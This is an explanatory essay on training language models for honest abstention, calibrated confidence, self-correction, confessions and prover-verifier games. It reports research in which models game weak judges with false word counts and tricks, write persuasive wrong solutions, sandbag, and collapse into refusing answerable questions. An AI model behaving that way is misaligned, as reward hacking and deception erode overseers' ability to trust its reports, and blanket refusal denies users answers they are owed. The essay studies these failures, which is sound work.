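This rule discourages false answers, but an unsupported answer can still be true. A model that is 95% sure from memory that the drug prevents strokes should still answer, even if neither of its sources tested that. To discourage unsupported claims, the grader would have to mark a claim wrong whenever the evidence doesn't justify it, and *q* would become the chance that the claim is supported. Self-RAG, which learned from GPT-4's labels to grade how well its own output was supported, came close to this, but most later experiments reward answers only for being true.

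### What abstention costs

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The table compares the result with ordinary right-or-wrong training for Llama 3.1 8B, which could read retrieved documents. MuSiQue, the hardest of the four question sets, requires combining facts from several passages.

| Questions | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
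|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four sets | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of four sets | With credit for declining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| MuSiQue | Right or wrong | 26.1% | 73.7% | 0.2% |
| MuSiQue | With credit for declining | 15.0% | 15.9% | 69.1% |

On average, the model avoided almost four wrong answers for each right one it gave up. On MuSiQue, the dataset most like a literature review, it gave up more than 40% of its right answers, and about half of its remaining answers were wrong.

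A fixed penalty also fits only one use, since a medical review needs a higher threshold than a casual question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to follow whatever accuracy target the user puts in the prompt. An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved the same way at every target.

They trace that failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know", a penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1 and 0, and a penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0. GRPO converts both pairs to −1 and +1. The division removes the size of the penalty, so the model can't learn that a higher target calls for more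 caution.

He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the largest rewards to keep training stable. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their version of Qwen3 4B declined to answer 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the target. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 points, which implies that only about 8% of its answers were right.

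Training can also go too far and make a model decline almost every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small reward for "I don't know" cut the share of medical exam questions that Qwen3 4B got wrong from 32.5% to 10.3%, and the model declined to answer 41%. The same reward made the smaller Granite 3.3 2B decline every question. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap".

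Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, reproduced the trap and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of questions it could usually answer and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points overall. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering the easier questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. Yet when they forced it to answer those questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

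Removing the rewards and penalties for the hard questions prevented the collapse. The penalties had apparently taught the model a general habit of refusing, even when it could answer. A developer might not notice the collapse, because the average reward rises during it. A model that refuses everything scores zero, which is better than a negative score. In a single run with a larger model, the habit eventually disappeared, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

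Che and colleagues recommend requiring the model to answer every question during training and report its confidence in each answer. After release, software can withhold the low-confidence answers. This works only if the reported confidence is realistic.

### Rewarding realistic confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence *s* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

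*R* = *c* − (*s* − *c*)²

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward works out to

*p*² − (*s* − *p*)²

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating a confidence equal to *p*, the probability that it is correct. The first term of *R* is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

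The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that each depend on two paragraphs, and removed one or both in two-thirds of them. The model therefore had to judge whether its evidence was complete, as it would with the two studies in the drug example. After this training, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after right-or-wrong training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

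The confidence scores were less good at identifying which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The reward also depended only on whether the answer matched the known one. If the model guessed right with both paragraphs missing, it got the highest reward by reporting full confidence in an answer that its evidence didn't support.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found larger drawbacks when they trained models on mathematics with the same reward. Accuracy was lower than with right-or-wrong training, at 54.8% instead of 56.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 52.1% instead of 59.5% for a version of Llama 8B. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 20 points for Qwen and 28 for Llama. Qwen's AUROC on those questions was 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to check.

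Their own method trains the model to give a second confidence score, for its reasoning. When the final answer is wrong, the reward falls as this score rises. When the answer is right, the reward falls if the two confidence scores differ. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced the gap on unfamiliar questions to 16 and 19 points, but Qwen's AUROC on those questions stayed at 0.54.

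Although this reward includes a score for reasoning, nothing in it checks the reasoning itself, which an auditor of research conclusions would need. A model that reaches a right answer through a bad inference gets the highest reward by reporting full confidence in both. For example, if the model uses a bad argument to conclude that the drug prevents strokes, and a later trial shows that it does, training on that answer would reward the model for being sure of the bad argument.

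### Training a model to correct itself

Other researchers have rewarded models for correcting their answers rather than for their confidence. The best-known early method is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each mathematics problem, without telling it whether the first was right.

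Simpler kinds of training had mostly taught the model to leave its answer alone. On the training problems, a model can earn just as much by giving its best answer first and repeating it as by learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

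bonus = *α* × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

When *α* is above zero, the model gets an extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and an extra penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The table lists the repair rates, harm rates and break-even accuracy calculated from the published results.

| Model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy |
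|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |

The training made the model somewhat better at fixing wrong answers, but it had a larger effect in stopping the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. It also made the model's first attempts more accurate.

SCoRe requires a program that can grade every answer during training. Such a program is easy to write for mathematics problems with known solutions, but hard to write for conclusions drawn from several papers. Tsui's training examples with corrections, described earlier, also reduced a model's blind spot, but the reduction was measured on inserted errors. Neither study tested its method on conclusions drawn from documents.

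### Confessions

A different approach leaves the answer alone and trains the model to report what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, the confession, which has three parts:

- **Objectives:** every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed.
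- **Compliance:** whether the answer followed each one, with reasons.
- **Uncertainties:** any ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a task, it can keep any reward it got for the answer and receive another for admitting that it cheated. The scoring model doesn't need labels showing which answers broke a rule, so developers can use the method on tasks where nobody has marked the violations.

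OpenAI reports a false negative rate of 4.4%, which is the probability that the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess, averaged over evaluations that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehavior. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not of violations, so the share of violations left unreported depends on how often the model broke a rule. It would be 11% if the model broke one in 40% of its answers, and 44% if it broke one in 10%. The 4.4% figure also doesn't describe ordinary use, where violations should be less common and may be of other kinds.

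A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that tested this. The researchers had a model write text in which each sentence had to contain a set number of words, and they deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting to score both the text and the confessions. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, such as "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The judge caught fewer and fewer of the bad answers, but over the same period the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

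Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing how hard it is to earn each reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick then earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick might also work half the time, but admitting it is easy, and the model can point to the trick as evidence. Even a weak judge can confirm a specific fault once the model has pointed it out. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a denial.

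Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. Results varied between evaluations, and confessions appeared to get worse on one that tested for deliberate underperformance. The researchers attribute most of those cases to borderline confessions, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

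The overall improvement doesn't prove that the model became more honest, because a model that checked its answer more thoroughly would also be unsure less often and name more of its faults. Thoroughness may be just as useful to someone reading the report.

### Why a sincere error is the hard case

According to OpenAI, almost all the cases where a model failed to confess to breaking a rule came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't detected. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it seriously limits the use of confessions in literature reviews, where a model may make a bad inference without recognizing it as bad.

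Here is how confessions might be expected to work on three faults in a cited report:

| Fault | What the model must recognize | Likely confession |
|---|---|---|
| It cited a page after reading only the search excerpt. | It never opened the page. | Probably accurate, because the record of its actions shows this |
| It added a figure from memory and attached a source. | The source doesn't contain the figure. | Accurate if the model knows it had no source or rereads the page |
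| It concluded from sources A and B that the drug prevents strokes. | The inference is bad. | Probably "complied", because the model still accepts the inference |

For the third fault, the confession might correctly list the objective "every conclusion must follow from the sources", but the model would have to use the same judgment that produced the error to assess whether it had complied. Gemma, for example, endorsed most of its own wrong trivia answers.

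The judge may not help either. In the word-count experiment, it could confirm an admission by counting the words in one sentence, but here the model has made no admission to confirm. If the judge also accepts the stroke argument, it will reward the model for reporting that it complied, and training will reinforce the mistake.

Better questions might help, since Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly only to the problems developers think to ask about. A developer who knows that models often combine findings that don't jointly support the conclusion could ask about that error directly. For every claim that a treatment prevents a disease, the developer could require the model to quote the passage that counted cases of the disease among people who took the treatment. The model could then report that it had no such passage, even if it still rated its conclusion as correct.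 Neither of OpenAI's posts reports a test of this kind.

A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought might sometimes catch what a confession leaves out. In many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, it did better than a monitor that read the confession, though some of the tests measured whether something such as a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. The chain of thought may also be unfaithful, and if it contains the same bad inference, the monitor still has to recognize it.

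### Does the reward produce better explanations or more persuasive ones?

If a judge rewards explanations that seem right, a model may learn to write convincing explanations for wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, describes how this can happen in ordinary assistant training. People who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so the reward model, a program trained to predict their ratings, learns to score those answers higher. A fluent fabrication can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. The risk would apply to a written argument for the stroke claim as much as to the claim itself. It might also help explain why more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores.

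Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train for explanations that are easy to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover had two roles:

| Role | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
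| Helpful | A correct solution that the verifier accepts |
| Sneaky | An incorrect solution that the verifier accepts |

The researchers alternated between training the verifier on solutions from both roles and training the prover against the improved verifier. The sneaky solutions force the verifier to check for real errors instead of relying on a confident style. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that the stricter verifier will accept.

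The reward must depend on the known answer as well as the verifier's score. If it depended only on the score, both roles would earn the same reward for the same text, and the "helpful" prover could be rewarded for a persuasive but wrong solution.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The prover trained only against a model, but people with limited time also got better at judging its helpful solutions. They got worse at judging its sneaky ones. Because one prover plays both roles, the training that made its correct solutions easier to check also taught it to write wrong ones with subtler errors. A developer would release it only in the helpful role, but its mistakes in that role may still be hard to spot.

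Training only for right answers produced the most accurate model, but people found its solutions hard to follow. The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but got fewer of them right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models. A solver trains only to find the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a weaker reader can check it. The paper reports no legibility tax with this method. The translator must stay faithful to the solver's solution, because removing a faulty step would hide the error from the checker.

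Applying this to research conclusions would require many sets of sources with a known verdict on what they jointly support, some of which could come from Cochrane reviews. The helpful writer would be rewarded for conclusions that matched the reviewers' and convinced the verifier, and the sneaky writer for conclusions that convinced the verifier but went further than the evidence. A verifier trained on enough of these conclusions might learn to reject the stroke claim even when the argument for it was well written. No published experiment appears to have tried this.
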